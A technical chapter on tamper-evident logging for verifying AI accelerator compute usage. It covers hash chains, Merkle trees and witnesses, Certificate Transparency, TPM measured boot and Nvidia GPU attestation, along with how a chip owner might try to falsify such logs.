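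*Faster Yet Safer* (Hoang, Wu and Yuan, 2022) describes QuickLog2, which protects a 256-byte record in 205 nanoseconds, compared with 362 for KennyLoggings. It holds only 48 bytes of secret material in memory, while KennyLoggings prepares 200,000 keys in advance, which take up 3.2 megabytes. KennyLoggings stores a tag with every record, whereas QuickLog2 combines all the tags into one. With only the combined tag, a verifier can tell that someone has changed the log, but not which record they changed.

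Both systems slow programs badly on busy machines. Their designers reported overheads of around 10%, and Mishra and Sekar measured similar overheads under the same light loads. Under heavier loads, they found that the systems slowed the test programs by a factor of 6 to 10 on one core, and that the overhead reached about 3,000% on eight cores.

*Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* (Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues, 2025) presents NITRO, in which cores don't have to take turns because each has its own key and its own combined tag. Each core signs only the records it creates, using MACs as signatures. On the 36-core test machine, the keys and the values used to derive new ones took up about 1.2 kilobytes in total. NITRO performed 10 to 25 times better than existing systems in stress tests and 2 to 10 times better on everyday programs such as a web browser.

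Speed matters partly because a logger that falls behind starts to lose records. Zhao and colleagues report that competing systems lost 31% to 98% of their log data under load. In their detailed results, that whole range comes from QuickLog2, and they did not test KennyLoggings. NITRO lost 0% to 2.2% in the same tests.

These losses come from the design of the whole logger, not just the time spent computing MACs. QuickLog2 is built on auditd, which discards records when it is overloaded. Zhao and colleagues added NITRO's cryptography to eAudit, a fast logger with no tamper detection. In a simulation of a mail server, eAudit's losses rose from 2% to 36%, while NITRO lost 0.4% with the same cryptography. NITRO's records are also smaller, averaging 24 bytes in that test against 850 for auditd, and NITRO moves them between buffers less often. With 16 simultaneous tasks, per-core signing explained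 80% of the differences in running time, but buffering explained more than half of the differences in lost records.

### From operating systems to accelerators

KennyLoggings protects each entry before queuing it. The same order carries over directly to an accelerator, which would sign each entry before it leaves the logging processor. NITRO's separate keys could carry over too, with one key for each chiplet so that a busy chiplet doesn't delay the others. To put the entries back in order, the verifier would need the chiplets' clocks to agree closely, as NITRO requires of its cores' clocks.

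Mishra and Sekar found another problem that applies to chips. In eAudit, each core emptied its own store of recent records only when it handled another system call. On a nearly idle machine, some cores did nothing for long periods, so the tamper window averaged close to 10 seconds and sometimes approached 100. A chiplet that sent its readings only when a new job began would have the same fault, so the logging processor should request readings on a timer.

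Mishra and Sekar assume that no intruder has full control of the machine when logging begins, and they aim to protect only the records made before an intruder gains it. That assumption fails for accelerator logs, because the owner has full control of the server from the day it arrives. The owner can tamper with any record the server's kernel makes, however quickly the kernel adds a MAC. A verifier would therefore learn very little from NITRO running on the host if the owner wanted to cheat.

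The three systems also use MACs, because public-key signatures were too slow to compute for every system call. MACs are acceptable when a company checks its own computers, but a log for rival states needs digital signatures.

An accelerator's log can add entries much more slowly. Mishra and Sekar's mail-server test produces about 96,000 events a second on one core, while chip 417 makes one entry a minute. If a simple logging processor took a tenth of a second to sign each entry, it would spend less than 0.2% of its time signing. If it logged one entry per kernel (here, a small GPU program), ten kernels a second would fully occupy it. At higher rates, it would have to hold unsigned entries in its own memory and sign them in batches.

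The tamper window also matters less for a running total than for an itemised log, because the next reading of a total includes any usage missed when the owner blocks a reading, while later log entries don't replace a blocked one. If an itemised log had a window of 250 milliseconds and recorded ten kernels a second, two or three kernel descriptions would be exposed to tampering at any moment.

### Counting what overload drops

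An itemised log can still receive entries faster than the logging processor can sign them. The processor could make the accelerator wait, which would keep the log complete but slow the owner's work. If it drops entries instead, the verifier must be able to tell entries lost to overload from entries that someone deleted.

Mishra and Sekar's system, WinSeal, deals with part of this problem. It gives each record a sequence number, which also determines the key for that record's MAC. In KennyLoggings and QuickLog2, one lost record puts the verifier's keys out of sync and makes every later check fail, but in WinSeal the records after a gap still verify. Mishra and Sekar warn, however, that an attacker could overload the machine so that it drops incriminating records. They leave administrators to decide whether a gap is a sign of attack.

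The logging processor should count the entries it drops and sign that count. It should number each entry before queueing it, so that a dropped entry always leaves a gap in the numbering. It should also add up the work recorded in the dropped entries and reserve buffer space for an entry that reports the loss.

Suppose chip 417 runs 1,000 kernels, numbered 50,001 to 51,000, in one second and performs 8 × 10^14 operations. The logging processor has time to sign entries for the first 200, which account for 1.6 × 10^14 operations. It then signs an entry stating that it dropped numbers 50,201 to 51,000, which account for 6.4 × 10^14 operations. The two amounts add up to the rise in the work counter, so the verifier knows how much work the log doesn't describe. A gap in the numbering without a signed loss entry is evidence of tampering or a fault.

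The owner could still cause an overload to hide what a job was. The verifier can remove the incentive by counting all dropped work as undeclared training. An owner who floods the logging processor will then reach the training limit sooner than one who keeps the log complete.

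## Linking entries with hash chains and Merkle trees

A signature protects a single entry, so if the log owner deletes one of chip 417's signed entries, the signatures on the others remain valid. Sequence numbers expose the gap, but an owner who stole the signing key could renumber and re-sign the rest. *The Checkpointed Local Log (CLL)* (Mih, 2026), an early draft standard for logs kept by the party that produces the records, notes that a verifier who receives a set of signed records cannot tell whether some were selectively left out. The remedy is to link the entries with hashes so that one short value, the log head, fixes the content and order of every entry.

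### Hash chains

In a hash chain, the logging processor computes each new head from the previous head and the new entry:

h_i = H(h_{i-1} || e_i)

Here H is a hash function such as SHA-256, e_i is the i-th entry, and || means joining two strings end to end. Each field of the entry needs a fixed length. Otherwise "12" followed by "3" would give the same string as "1" followed by "23", and two different entries could have the same hash.

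A toy hash function shows how tampering affects the chain. It multiplies the previous head by 31, adds the new entry, and takes the remainder after dividing by 997. The chain starts from the chip's number, 417, and the entries are the units of work in four successive minutes: 48, 51, 96 and 47. The first head is 14, the remainder when 31 × 417 + 48 = 12,975 is divided by 997.

| Log | Entries | Successive heads | Final head |
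|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine | 48, 51, 96, 47 | 14, 485, 176, 518 | 518 |
| Third entry altered | 48, 51, 16, 47 | 14, 485, 96, 32 | 32 |
| Third entry removed | 48, 51, 47 | 14, 485, 127 | 127 |
| Second and third swapped | 48, 96, 51, 47 | 14, 530, 529, 494 | 494 |

Each change alters every head from that point on, so a verifier who knows that the final head should be 518 will detect all three. With this toy function, though, the owner could easily hide a change by lowering the third entry to 16 and then changing the fourth to 533, which gives 518 again. Nobody knows how to find such a replacement entry when the hash function is SHA-256.

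### Why the owner must not be the only one holding the head

If only the owner has the head, the chain can't prove that the log is unaltered. As with any unprotected hash, an owner who changes the third entry to 16 can recompute the heads that follow, replacing 176 and 518 with 96 and 32, and every link in the new file will be correct.

The logging processor can prevent this by signing the head, since the owner cannot get a signature on 32. An anchor also prevents it, because the verifier already holds 518. It still works if the owner later steals the signing key, but it protects only the entries made before it. It also shows that those entries existed by the time the verifier received it. Under Mih's draft, producers may not claim more for entries made after the last outside checkpoint than for an unwitnessed log.

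Chaining also reduces the number of signatures needed. One signed head covers all the entries before it, so the logging processor can hash many entries and sign once. It can move unsigned entries out of its own memory as long as it first hashes each one into the head. If the owner then edits an entry on disk, the entry won't match the next signed head.

A chain's drawback is that checking one entry against a later head requires every entry in between. A year of minute-by-minute readings from chip 417 is 525,600 entries, or about 74 MB at 140 bytes each. The whole fleet's readings total 736 GB, which a computer hashing 500 MB a second would process in about 25 minutes. Hourly anchors reduce the reading required, because a verifier who has kept them all can check any one entry by reading the 60 entries from its hour. A chain is therefore adequate for minute-by-minute readings if the verifier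 may read the whole log. It works poorly for logs with an entry for every kernel, and for owners who want to reveal a few entries and keep the rest private.

### Merkle trees and inclusion proofs

A Merkle tree replaces the chain with pairs. The logging processor hashes each entry to make a leaf, hashes neighbouring leaves together in pairs, then pairs up the results until one hash remains. That last hash, the root, serves as the log head. With eight entries, the tree has eight leaves and seven further hashes:

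```
                   N1-8
             /              \
         N1-4                N5-8
        /    \              /    \
     N1-2    N3-4        N5-6    N7-8
     /  \    /  \        /  \    /  \
    L1  L2  L3  L4      L5  L6  L7  L8
```

L5 and L6 are the hashes of entries 5 and 6, N5-6 is the hash of L5 and L6 together, and N1-8 is the root. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling) adds the byte 0x00 before an entry and 0x01 before a pair of hashes, then hashes the result. Without these prefixes, the owner could pass off the 64 bytes of L5 and L6 as a single entry, because they would hash to N5-6 and leave the root unchanged.

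Suppose the verifier holds the root and the owner produces entry 6. An inclusion proof shows that this entry is in the log at position 6. The owner supplies three hashes, L5, N7-8 and N1-4, and the verifier works up the tree:

1. Hash entry 6 to get L6.
2. Hash L5 and L6 to get N5-6.
3. Hash N5-6 and N7-8 to get N5-8.
4. Hash N1-4 and N5-8 to get N1-8, and compare it with the root.

If the owner had changed the entry, L6 and every hash above it would be different. The other seven entries stay private if each contains some random bytes, as hashed job descriptions should.

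Each doubling of the log adds one hash to an inclusion proof. A year's log has 525,600 entries, which is between 2^19 (524,288) and 2^20 (1,048,576), so a proof needs at most 20 hashes, or 640 bytes with SHA-256.

To extend the tree, the logging processor only needs to store one hash for each complete block of entries whose size is a power of two. After exactly a year there are four blocks, of 524,288, 1,024, 256 and 32 entries. There are never more than 19 during the year, so 608 bytes of protected memory is enough, compared with 32 bytes for a chain. The owner's server can store the rest of the tree and produce the proofs, since the root computed from a wrong proof will not match the signed one.

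### Proving that the old log is part of the new one

A verifier who has the log's root from 14:00 and receives a new root at 15:00 wants to know that the owner has only added entries. A consistency proof shows that the new log begins with all the old log's entries, unchanged and in the same order.

Suppose the old log had six entries and the new one has eight. In the old tree, N1-4 and N5-6 sat directly under the root. The owner supplies N1-4, N5-6 and N7-8. The verifier then does two calculations:

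1. Hash N1-4 and N5-6. The result must equal the old root.
2. Hash N5-6 and N7-8 to get N5-8, then hash N1-4 and N5-8. The result must equal the new root.

Both roots are computed from the same N1-4 and N5-6, which commit to the first six entries. If the owner had altered entry 3 in the meantime, N1-4 would have changed. The old value would then not produce the new root, and the new value would not produce the old one.

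The length of the proof depends on where the old log ended. If the old log had four entries, its root was N1-4, which the verifier already has, so the owner would only need to supply N5-8. With three entries, the owner would have to supply L3, L4, N1-2 and N5-8. Laurie and colleagues put the maximum at one hash more than the longest inclusion proof, so a proof for a year of entries needs at most 21 hashes, or 672 bytes.

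Inclusion and consistency proofs both work well when log entries record a running total. To check chip 417's work for the year, the verifier needs the first and last readings, an inclusion proof for each, and a consistency proof between the roots, about 2 KB in all. This check would miss a counter reset in the middle of the year, so the verifier also needs a way to find fault entries.

### Crosby and Wallach's history tree

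*Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) introduced the idea of proving consistency between versions of a growing Merkle tree. Its "history tree" differs from the tree described above mainly in how it treats incomplete branches.

Earlier work on secure logs mostly aimed at forward integrity, which protects only entries made before an intruder takes over the machine. Mishra and Sekar's system has the same limit. Crosby and Wallach instead assume that the logger is dishonest from the start. Clients send events to the logger, which returns a signed commitment (a log head) after each one. Auditors, at least one of whom must be honest, collect these commitments and demand proofs from the logger. Crosby and Wallach trust a client only while it is submitting an event, because it might later conspire with the logger to remove that event.

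This is close to the position of a compute log's verifier, with the logging processor as the client and the log owner as the logger. But Crosby and Wallach require clients to pass each commitment to auditors immediately, and a logging processor can send it only through the owner's network. The verifier therefore needs a schedule of expected heads and must investigate any that arrive late.

Crosby and Wallach tested a prototype on an ordinary 2.4 GHz dual-core computer. They collected four million system-log events from 13 servers and replayed them 20 times to make a log of 80 million. A proof for a random event averaged 3,100 bytes, while a hash chain would need about 800 MB.

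| Operation | Rate per second |
|---|---|
| Add an event and sign the new head | 1,750 |
| Add an event, with signing done elsewhere | 10,500 |
| Prove inclusion of a recent event, held in memory | 8,600 |
| Prove inclusion of a random event, read from disk | 32 |

Signing took 83% of the time needed to add an event. Crosby and Wallach estimate that signing only one head in 16 would raise the rate to 17,000 events a second. The prototype used SHA-1 and 1,024-bit DSA signatures, which are now obsolete, but its rates still give a sense of scale. The example fleet produces 167 entries a second, a tenth of what this 2009 computer could handle. If each chip logged ten kernel entries a second, the fleet would produce 100,000 entries a second, well above the 38,000 the prototype could handle when it only inserted events.

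Crosby and Wallach argue that a log nobody audits offers no protection. If the logger knows that nobody will ever check a particular head, it can tamper freely with the entries that only that head covers, so every head must have some chance of being audited. They also object to comparing hash chains and trees only on adding entries, where hash chains appear more efficient, because this leaves out the unavoidable work of auditing.

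Auditors can check a random sample of heads. If they check 5% of the heads and the owner has tampered with 100, the owner has about a 0.6% chance of escaping detection. If the owner has tampered with only one, that chance is 95%. Sampling therefore works well against an owner who has to falsify many logs to hide a large training run, but poorly against a single important change.

Crosby and Wallach also let each node store a summary of the entries below it, a technique they call Merkle aggregation. In a compute log, the summary could be a flag that is set if any entry below the node reports a fault. The owner could then list every fault entry and prove the list complete without showing the ordinary entries, because the verifier would check that no omitted branch has the flag set. This would expose the counter reset that the two-reading check misses.

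The same summaries let the owner delete old entries under an agreed rule and prove that nothing else was deleted. In one test, keeping only the events from one server let Crosby and Wallach delete 98% of the events and 95% of the tree's nodes. The logger may then be unable to produce consistency proofs for heads from the deleted period, so auditors must check those heads before the deletion.

### Forks and witnesses

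A consistency proof compares two heads that the verifier already has. It cannot reveal a head that the verifier never saw.

Suppose two treaty partners check chip 417, and the owner splits its log into two versions from 14:00, perhaps by restoring an old state of the logging processor or stealing its key. The first version records 48 units a minute and the second records 5. The owner always sends the first partner heads from the first version and the second partner heads from the second. Both partners get valid signatures and consistency proofs every hour, because each version is append-only. The owner could also show a sole verifier a false version and keep the true one for its own accounts.

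The partners can expose the fork by comparing heads. If two signed heads are for logs of the same length but their hashes differ, the pair is evidence that any third party can check. If the lengths differ, the partners can demand a consistency proof, which the owner cannot produce.

A witness is an outside party that routinely makes this comparison. It stores the latest head it has accepted for each log and signs a new head only if it extends that one. Under the *Transparency Log Witness Protocol*, a log submits its new head, the length of the log at the last head the witness signed, and a consistency proof. The witness checks the log's signature, compares the submitted length with its own record, and verifies the proof. If the log has not grown, the two roots must be identical. The witness saves the new head before replying with a dated signature.

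The witness must check and save in a single step. Otherwise, a request for a shorter log could pass the check before the witness accepts a longer one, then overwrite the longer log's record. The witness would then return to an earlier state and could sign a second version of the log.

A witness needs only a head and a log length for each chip, which take about 40 bytes, so it could follow all 10,000 chips with 400 KB. Witnesses never see the entries, which helps the owner keep them private, but it also means witnesses cannot check whether the entries are true and cannot replace any that the owner loses.

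A verifier can require signatures from several witnesses, say 5 out of 7. To maintain a fork, the owner then needs five signatures on each version, or ten in all. An honest witness signs only one version, so at least three of the seven would have to be dishonest and sign both. Under a 4-out-of-7 rule, one dishonest witness would be enough. The stricter rule tolerates fewer failures, since no head can pass if three witnesses are offline.

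The calculation assumes that the witnesses are independent and both partners choose from the same seven. If each partner used a separate group, the owner could show each group a different version of the log. Under Mih's draft, a witness run by the log's producer counts only as a replica. In a treaty, the obvious choice is for each partner to run a witness and accept only heads that the other partner's witness has also signed.

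### Certificate Transparency

Certificate Transparency is the main deployed precedent for these structures. Browsers identify websites by certificates, which are signed statements that a public key belongs to a site. Hundreds of organisations have been able to issue them, and a careless or dishonest issuer can certify an impostor. Certificate Transparency puts certificates in public logs so a site's owner can find any it did not request.

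When an issuer submits a certificate, the log returns a signed timestamp that commits it to adding the certificate to its Merkle tree within a set time. The log also publishes signed tree heads, which contain the root and the number of entries. Monitors download the new entries, check that each tree head extends the last, and search for suspicious certificates. Chrome accepts a public certificate only with timestamps from at least two logs with different operators, or from three logs if the certificate is valid for more than 180 days.

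*CTng* (Kong, James and colleagues, 2026) counts six log operators and 13 organisations that run monitors. It reports that the deployed system has no mechanism to detect a log that shows different versions to different people. Researchers have proposed "gossip" protocols for comparing tree heads, but nobody has deployed them. In the specification, Laurie and colleagues acknowledge the gap and say that users must treat each log as a trusted third party. Chrome's requirement for two operators reduces the risk, but Kong and colleagues point out that the issuer, who may be the dishonest party, chooses the logs. In their design, monitors jointly sign one consistent view of all the logs. A prototype with 32 monitors tolerates eight dishonest ones.

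In *End of Life Plan for RFC 6962 Certificate Transparency Logs*, Aas (2025) announced that Let's Encrypt, a large certificate issuer, would stop adding to its older Certificate Transparency logs on 30 November 2025 and shut them down on 28 February 2026. The replacements use the Static CT API, which publishes the tree as ordinary files that monitors can download. According to *Chrome CT Policy changes to accept static-ct-api logs*, the new logs must add a certificate within a minute of promising to do so.

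Witness networks are at an earlier stage. transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* describes 15 ArmoredWitness devices, small open-source machines looked after by custodians in different places. One team at Google is responsible for all of them, so they count as one independent organisation. In 2026, transparency.dev listed Google's staging witnesses and described its production witness as still in preparation. IPng Networks, which also runs certificate logs, offers testing and staging witnesses.

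*Merkle Tree Certificates* (Benjamin, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) proposes a successor to today's certificates that is closer to a log kept by its owner. The issuer maintains its own log, and outside parties sign the log's heads after checking that it is append-only. A certificate consists of an entry, an inclusion proof and those signatures. The proposal is still a draft, and the IETF, the body that sets internet standards, dates its latest revision 1 November 2026.

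Certificate logs have two advantages over compute logs. They are public, so anyone can monitor them, whereas a compute log may have only one or two verifiers. Browsers also require proof that a website's certificate was logged before they accept it, but an accelerator works just as well if its entry never reaches the log.

### One tree per chip or one per data centre

The fleet's owner could keep 10,000 separate trees, one for each chip, or put every chip's entries into a single tree.

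| | One tree per chip | One tree per data centre |
|---|---|---|
| Heads an hour | 10,000 | 1 |
| Entries in a tree after a year | 525,600 | 5.3 billion |
| Longest inclusion proof | 20 hashes, 640 bytes | 33 hashes, 1,056 bytes |
| Who builds the tree | Each logging processor | The owner's server, or an extra trusted machine |
| What the verifier sees if a chip stops reporting | A missing head | A normal root |

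The combined tree takes much less work to anchor and witness, but it can hide omissions. Suppose the fleet makes 600,000 entries between 14:00 and 15:00, and the owner's server leaves out the 60 from chip 417. The root at 15:00 is still valid, the remaining 599,940 entries all have valid inclusion proofs, and the new tree is consistent with the old one. These proofs show only that entries added to the tree are still there, so they don't reveal the missing 60.

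If chip 417's entries return at 15:01, its sequence numbers will jump by 60. The verifier will notice the jump only after separating that chip's entries from the other chips' and checking them in order. If the owner leaves a chip out permanently, there is no jump to find. The owner in the earlier example, who had to hide a sixth of a training run, could leave 1,700 chips out of the tree. With separate trees, 1,700 heads would be missing in the first hour.

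A fault in a combined tree also affects every chip that shares it. IPng Networks retired a certificate log in September 2025 because a software bug had put incorrect data into its tree at two positions, both more than four million entries in. Such errors cannot be corrected in an append-only log, so the operator had to start a replacement. In a data centre with one tree, a similar bug would mean starting a new log for all 10,000 chips.

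A two-level design, based here on general principles, avoids most of these problems. Each chip keeps its own tree. Every hour, its logging processor signs a summary containing its identity, the hour, the number of entries, the work counter and its log head. The owner's server puts the summaries into a fleet tree in which each registered chip has a fixed slot, so the verifier knows where chip 417's summary should be and can see if the slot is empty. transparency.dev's *Verifiable data structures* describes a related structure, the verifiable map, in which a name always leads to the same leaf.

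The fleet tree needs 14 levels for 10,000 slots. A full proof for one entry contains 20 hashes from the chip's tree and 14 from the fleet tree, 1,088 bytes in all. The witnesses sign one root an hour. The verifier can also download all 10,000 summaries and recompute the root to check every slot. At 140 bytes each, the summaries total about 1.4 MB an hour.

The hour and the entry count stop the owner from filling a slot with an old summary. An idle chip still makes an entry every minute, so its count should rise by 60 an hour even if its work counter doesn't move. With Merkle aggregation, each node of the fleet tree could also carry the number of new entries below it. The root should then show 600,000 new entries for the hour, or 599,940 if chip 417's entries were missing. The owner could hide the shortfall by inflating another chip's count, so the verifier must still compare a sample of the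 counts with the signed summaries.

Fixed slots don't reveal chips that never had a slot. To find those chips, the verifier needs a list from a source other than the owner, such as the manufacturer's sales records or a physical inspection.

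## Measured boot as a working example

Many PCs and servers already contain a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a small trusted chip that protects a log held in untrusted storage. In a process called measured boot, this log records the software that the machine loads as it starts up. Measured boot combines a hash chain, a signing key and a remote verifier on a machine that its owner controls, so it is a useful test of how a tamper-evident log works in practice.

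In this field, to measure a program means to hash it. A measurement identifies the program's code but doesn't record how long the program ran. Unlike secure boot, measured boot lets any software run and leaves the verifier to judge it afterwards.

### From the first measurement to the signed quote

A TPM has 24 platform configuration registers (PCRs), as Lacko and Švenda (2026) explain in *TPMSpy*. Software can only extend a register, not set it to a chosen value. When software extends a register, the TPM replaces the old value with a hash of that value and the new measurement, as in a hash chain. With SHA-256, the 24 registers take up 768 bytes, however many measurements they cover.

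A small piece of built-in code runs first when the machine starts, and it does four things:

1. It measures the next component, usually the firmware.
2. It sends the measurement to the TPM, which extends a register.
3. It adds the measurement and a description to the event log, in ordinary memory.
4. It starts the component, which then does the same for the one after it.

Measured boot records each component's hash in the register before the component runs, so malicious software can edit the event log but can't remove its own hash from the register.

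*Design and Implementation of a TCG-based Integrity Measurement Architecture* (Sailer, Zhang and colleagues, 2004) describes how a verifier checks the result remotely. The verifier sends a nonce, a random number used only once. The TPM signs the register values together with the nonce to produce a signed statement called a quote. The owner's server returns the quote and the event log. The verifier checks that the signing key belongs to a genuine TPM, that the signature is valid and that the nonce matches the one it sent. It then replays the log by repeating every extension from the starting value, and compares the final values with those in the quote. If they match, it looks up each measurement in a list of approved software.

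Without the nonce, the owner could send a quote from last week, when the machine ran approved software. The nonce must also be unpredictable, or the owner could collect quotes for likely values in advance.

### Three events and a deletion

The toy hash function from the hash-chain example (multiply by 31, add, keep the remainder after dividing by 997) can stand in for SHA-256. The register starts at 0, and three components extend it: the firmware (120), the bootloader (345) that loads the operating system, and the operating system's kernel (678). Its value becomes 120, then 77, then 74. The TPM signs 74 and the nonce.

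Suppose the approved bootloader has the measurement 300, so 345 is a modified version that the owner wants to hide.

| Log sent to the verifier | Measurements | Replayed values | Matches the quote? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine | 120, 345, 678 | 120, 77, 74 | Yes |
| Bootloader deleted | 120, 678 | 120, 410 | No |
| Bootloader replaced by the approved one | 120, 300, 678 | 120, 32, 673 | No |

Both false logs fail because replaying them doesn't produce 74, the value the TPM signed. The genuine log passes the replay, but it lists the unapproved bootloader, which the verifier can see. The owner could also refuse to send a log, which would leave the verifier with a register value and no log to explain it.

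### Continuing the list after start-up

Most of these measurements stop once the operating system is running. If an administrator installs a new kernel, the TPM does not receive that kernel's measurement until the next restart, according to Intel's attestation documentation.

Linux's Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA), which Sailer and colleagues designed at IBM, continues the measurements after boot. Before running a program, shared library or kernel module for the first time, the kernel hashes it, adds the hash to a list in memory and extends a TPM register. In one test, Sailer's team installed a rootkit, a set of tools that hides an intruder. Entry 110 in the list held the hash of the genuine system logger. After the attack, entry 525 had the same program name but a different hash.

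IMA adds little delay, mainly because it doesn't measure unchanged files again. On a 2.4 GHz desktop, Sailer and colleagues found that recording a new file took about 5.4 milliseconds, nearly all of it spent on the TPM and the new list entry. Checking a file that was already recorded and had not changed took 0.08 microseconds, and over 99.9% of checks were of this kind. For large new files, hashing adds about 13 milliseconds per megabyte. A desktop machine collected only 500 to 600 entries in a week, so the TPM extensions took about three seconds in total.

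*Supporting Security Sensitive Tenants in a Bare-Metal Cloud* (2019) reports no noticeable slowdown even when IMA measured every file involved in compiling the Linux kernel. The verifier requested quotes repeatedly while the machine ran, and it detected an unapproved script in under a second.

The list also takes up memory, which matters on small machines or long-running ones. Sassu (2026), in *ima: Introduce staging mechanism*, proposed letting administrators move old entries out of the kernel, since the TPM register protects their integrity wherever they are. Zohar (2025), reviewing an earlier version in *ima: Add support for staging measurements for deletion and trimming*, warned that existing verifiers would fail to match the registers after such a move. The register cannot restore lost entries, so the owner has to save the removed ones and join them to the rest before a verifier can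 replay the list.

At 5.4 milliseconds per entry, a TPM is easily fast enough for a usage log with one reading a minute. But it could handle only about 184 extensions a second, too few for a chip that logs 1,000 GPU kernels a second.

### What measured boot misses

The registers return to their starting values at every restart, and the event log starts again. Suppose a verifier checks a server at 14:00 and again at 15:00. At 14:10 the owner restarts it with unapproved software, and at 14:50 restarts it with the approved software. Both quotes are genuine and both logs replay correctly, but they contain no record of the 40 minutes when the server ran unapproved software.

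Sailer and colleagues suggest adding a TPM counter that survives restarts and goes up at each one. If the trusted kernel puts the counter's value in the measurement list, the 14:00 list cannot be the beginning of the 15:00 list, so the verifier knows the machine restarted. TPM 2.0, the current version of the standard, includes a count of resets in its quotes for a similar purpose. Either way, the verifier learns that a session is missing but not what the machine did during it.

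Code can also fail to measure what it should. If a component starts the next one without measuring it, the register and the event log both lack the measurement, so they still match. Even Lacko and Švenda's tool, which records all traffic between a virtual machine and its TPM, cannot detect a component that nothing measured. IMA's designers had this problem with scripts, which the kernel treats as ordinary files. They changed the bash shell to measure scripts before running them. An unmodified shell runs scripts without measuring them, so the verifier has to reject any machine that has run one.

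The most serious limit for usage logging is that a correct quote shows what the machine loaded, not how much work it did afterward. IMA makes this worse by skipping repeats, so a training program leaves a single entry whether it runs once for a minute or a thousand times over a year.

The TPM itself may also fail. According to Microsoft's *TPM Replay*, the first 16 registers can be trusted because they reset only when the whole TPM does. Lacko and Švenda cite attacks that broke the assumption that the TPM and the machine always restart together. Researchers reset some TPMs while the rest of the machine kept running, then supplied measurements that hid the attacker's presence. Other researchers interfered with the main processor's power supply to expose the internal state of TPMs that run as firmware inside it. Newer designs built into the processor have no exposed connection to the TPM, so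 an attacker would have to open the chip's package to reach it.

### When honest machines fail the check

A replay can also fail when nobody has cheated. *Reconstructing an invalid TPM event log* (mjg59, 2023) describes a machine where this happened. Register 7 records whether secure boot is on and which keys the machine trusts. An Intel security feature extended this register before the firmware started. The firmware then had to recalculate the measurement for the event log, and it got a different result.

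The replay therefore failed, and the log could no longer show whether secure boot was on. A mismatch doesn't show which entry is wrong, so it casts doubt on every entry for that register. To find the error, mjg59 recorded the signals sent to the TPM during start-up. The log replayed correctly once the firmware's value was replaced with the one the TPM had received.

Lacko and Švenda looked for such problems systematically. They tested versions of systemd (the program that starts services on most major Linux distributions) released from 2020 to 2025, starting each one 1,000 times. The event log matched the traffic they recorded but was incomplete. IMA and some parts of systemd write their measurements to two other files, so a verifier who asks only for the standard event log cannot reproduce the registers those measurements extend. One systemd component had also been making a measurement since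 2016 that was not documented until 2021.

Verifiers also have bugs. *TPM PCR0 differs from reconstruction*, a help page for the Linux firmware updater fwupd, lists four possible explanations for a mismatch: an error in the event log, an error in fwupd's calculation, a hardware failure, or malware. fwupd's developers had already fixed several bugs in that calculation.

Frequent false alarms would help a dishonest log owner. If accidental faults made the replay fail for 1% of the example fleet, the verifier would have 100 unexplained logs, and a falsified log could be mistaken for another faulty one. A usage log should therefore have one published format, and the logging processor should write each entry and update the log head from the same bytes. That would prevent the fault that mjg59 found, where one component extended the register and another wrote the log.

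### Attestation on Nvidia GPUs

Nvidia's data-centre GPUs can also sign measurements. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) reconstruct how the H100 does this in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*. At start-up, the GPU derives an attestation key from its fused-in secret key and measurements of its firmware, so the attestation key depends on the firmware as well as the chip. A chain of certificates links the attestation key to Nvidia.

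The verifier checks the certificates, asks Nvidia whether it has revoked any of them, and then requests a signed report. The report has 64 records, each with the hash of a measured component, such as firmware or a configuration. The verifier downloads reference values from Nvidia and compares them with the records. As with a TPM, a nonce shows that the report is new.

The GPU uses the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM), a standard set of messages for identifying devices, collecting their measurements and setting up encrypted connections. Nvidia's network devices also support SPDM, and their documentation, *NVIDIA Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* (2025), lists separate commands for requesting certificates and measurements. The manufacturer of a logging processor could use the same kind of exchange to deliver a signed work counter.

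Today's reports contain no such counter. Nvidia's *GPU Claims* lists 31 claims that Nvidia's software can produce about a GPU after checking a report. They cover the GPU's model and identity, its driver and firmware versions, whether secure boot and debugging are on, and whether the nonce and measurements match. None gives the number of operations, jobs or hours of use. If chip 417 sat idle for a year while an identical chip ran at full speed, their firmware measurements would be the same.

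The newer Blackwell generation works the same way. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes attestation as a signed measurement of the software loaded at launch. A verifier can combine the GPU's report with one from the processor that runs the customer's virtual machine. Intel (2026) offers a service that checks both reports for H100 and B200 GPUs.

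Checking the processor as well matters because the GPU's measurements don't cover the kernel driver, the host software that controls the GPU. In *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a thread on Nvidia's developer forum, a user reports loading a modified driver and still passing the check. According to the reply, the GPU measures its fuses and firmware, including firmware that the driver loads onto it, but not the driver itself. A usage figure that reaches the verifier through the driver could therefore be false even when the GPU's report is correct.

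GPU attestation can also produce false alarms. Nvidia can repair some Hopper GPUs by permanently turning off faulty memory channels, which changes the measurements. Nvidia's advisory on HBM3 memory repair explains that older drivers then report a mismatch, although the GPU is working as intended. A usage log would need a signed entry for such repairs so that the verifier can tell an authorised change from tampering.

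### From boot log to usage log

The table sets out what a usage log can take from measured boot and what it has to change, based on general principles.

| Part | Measured boot | Usage log |
|---|---|---|
| Protected value | Registers that restart at each boot | Log head that continues across boots |
| Full log | Ordinary memory or disk | The owner's disks |
| New entry | When a component loads | Every minute, and at each start |
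| Content | Hash of code | Counter reading |
| Test of an entry | Compare with approved hashes | Compare with earlier readings and the chip's maximum speed |
| Request for a fresh signature | Nonce | Nonce |
| Missed event | Often no trace | Signed loss entry or visible gap |

The usage log can also include a measured boot record. If the logging processor measures its own firmware at start-up and records the hash in the log, the verifier knows which code produced the readings that follow.

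A server's existing TPM could not take over the whole job, because it extends its registers with whatever the host sends, including false readings.

Persistence means that each session starts from the state where the last one ended. At every restart, the logging processor would sign a start entry with a boot number, the previous log head and the work counter. Suppose chip 417 ends boot 61 at 14:35 with its counter at 814,080 units. It runs as boot 62 until 14:50, then restarts as boot 63 with the counter at 814,800. If the owner deletes every entry from boot 62, the boot number jumps from 61 to 63, the previous log head in the new start entry doesn't match the end of boot 61, and 720 units of work are unaccounted for. With measured boot, the new event log would contain no trace of those 15 minutes. This protection works only if the owner can't restore the logging processor's memory to an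 earlier state. A nonce doesn't protect against that, because a processor with old memory can still sign a new nonce.

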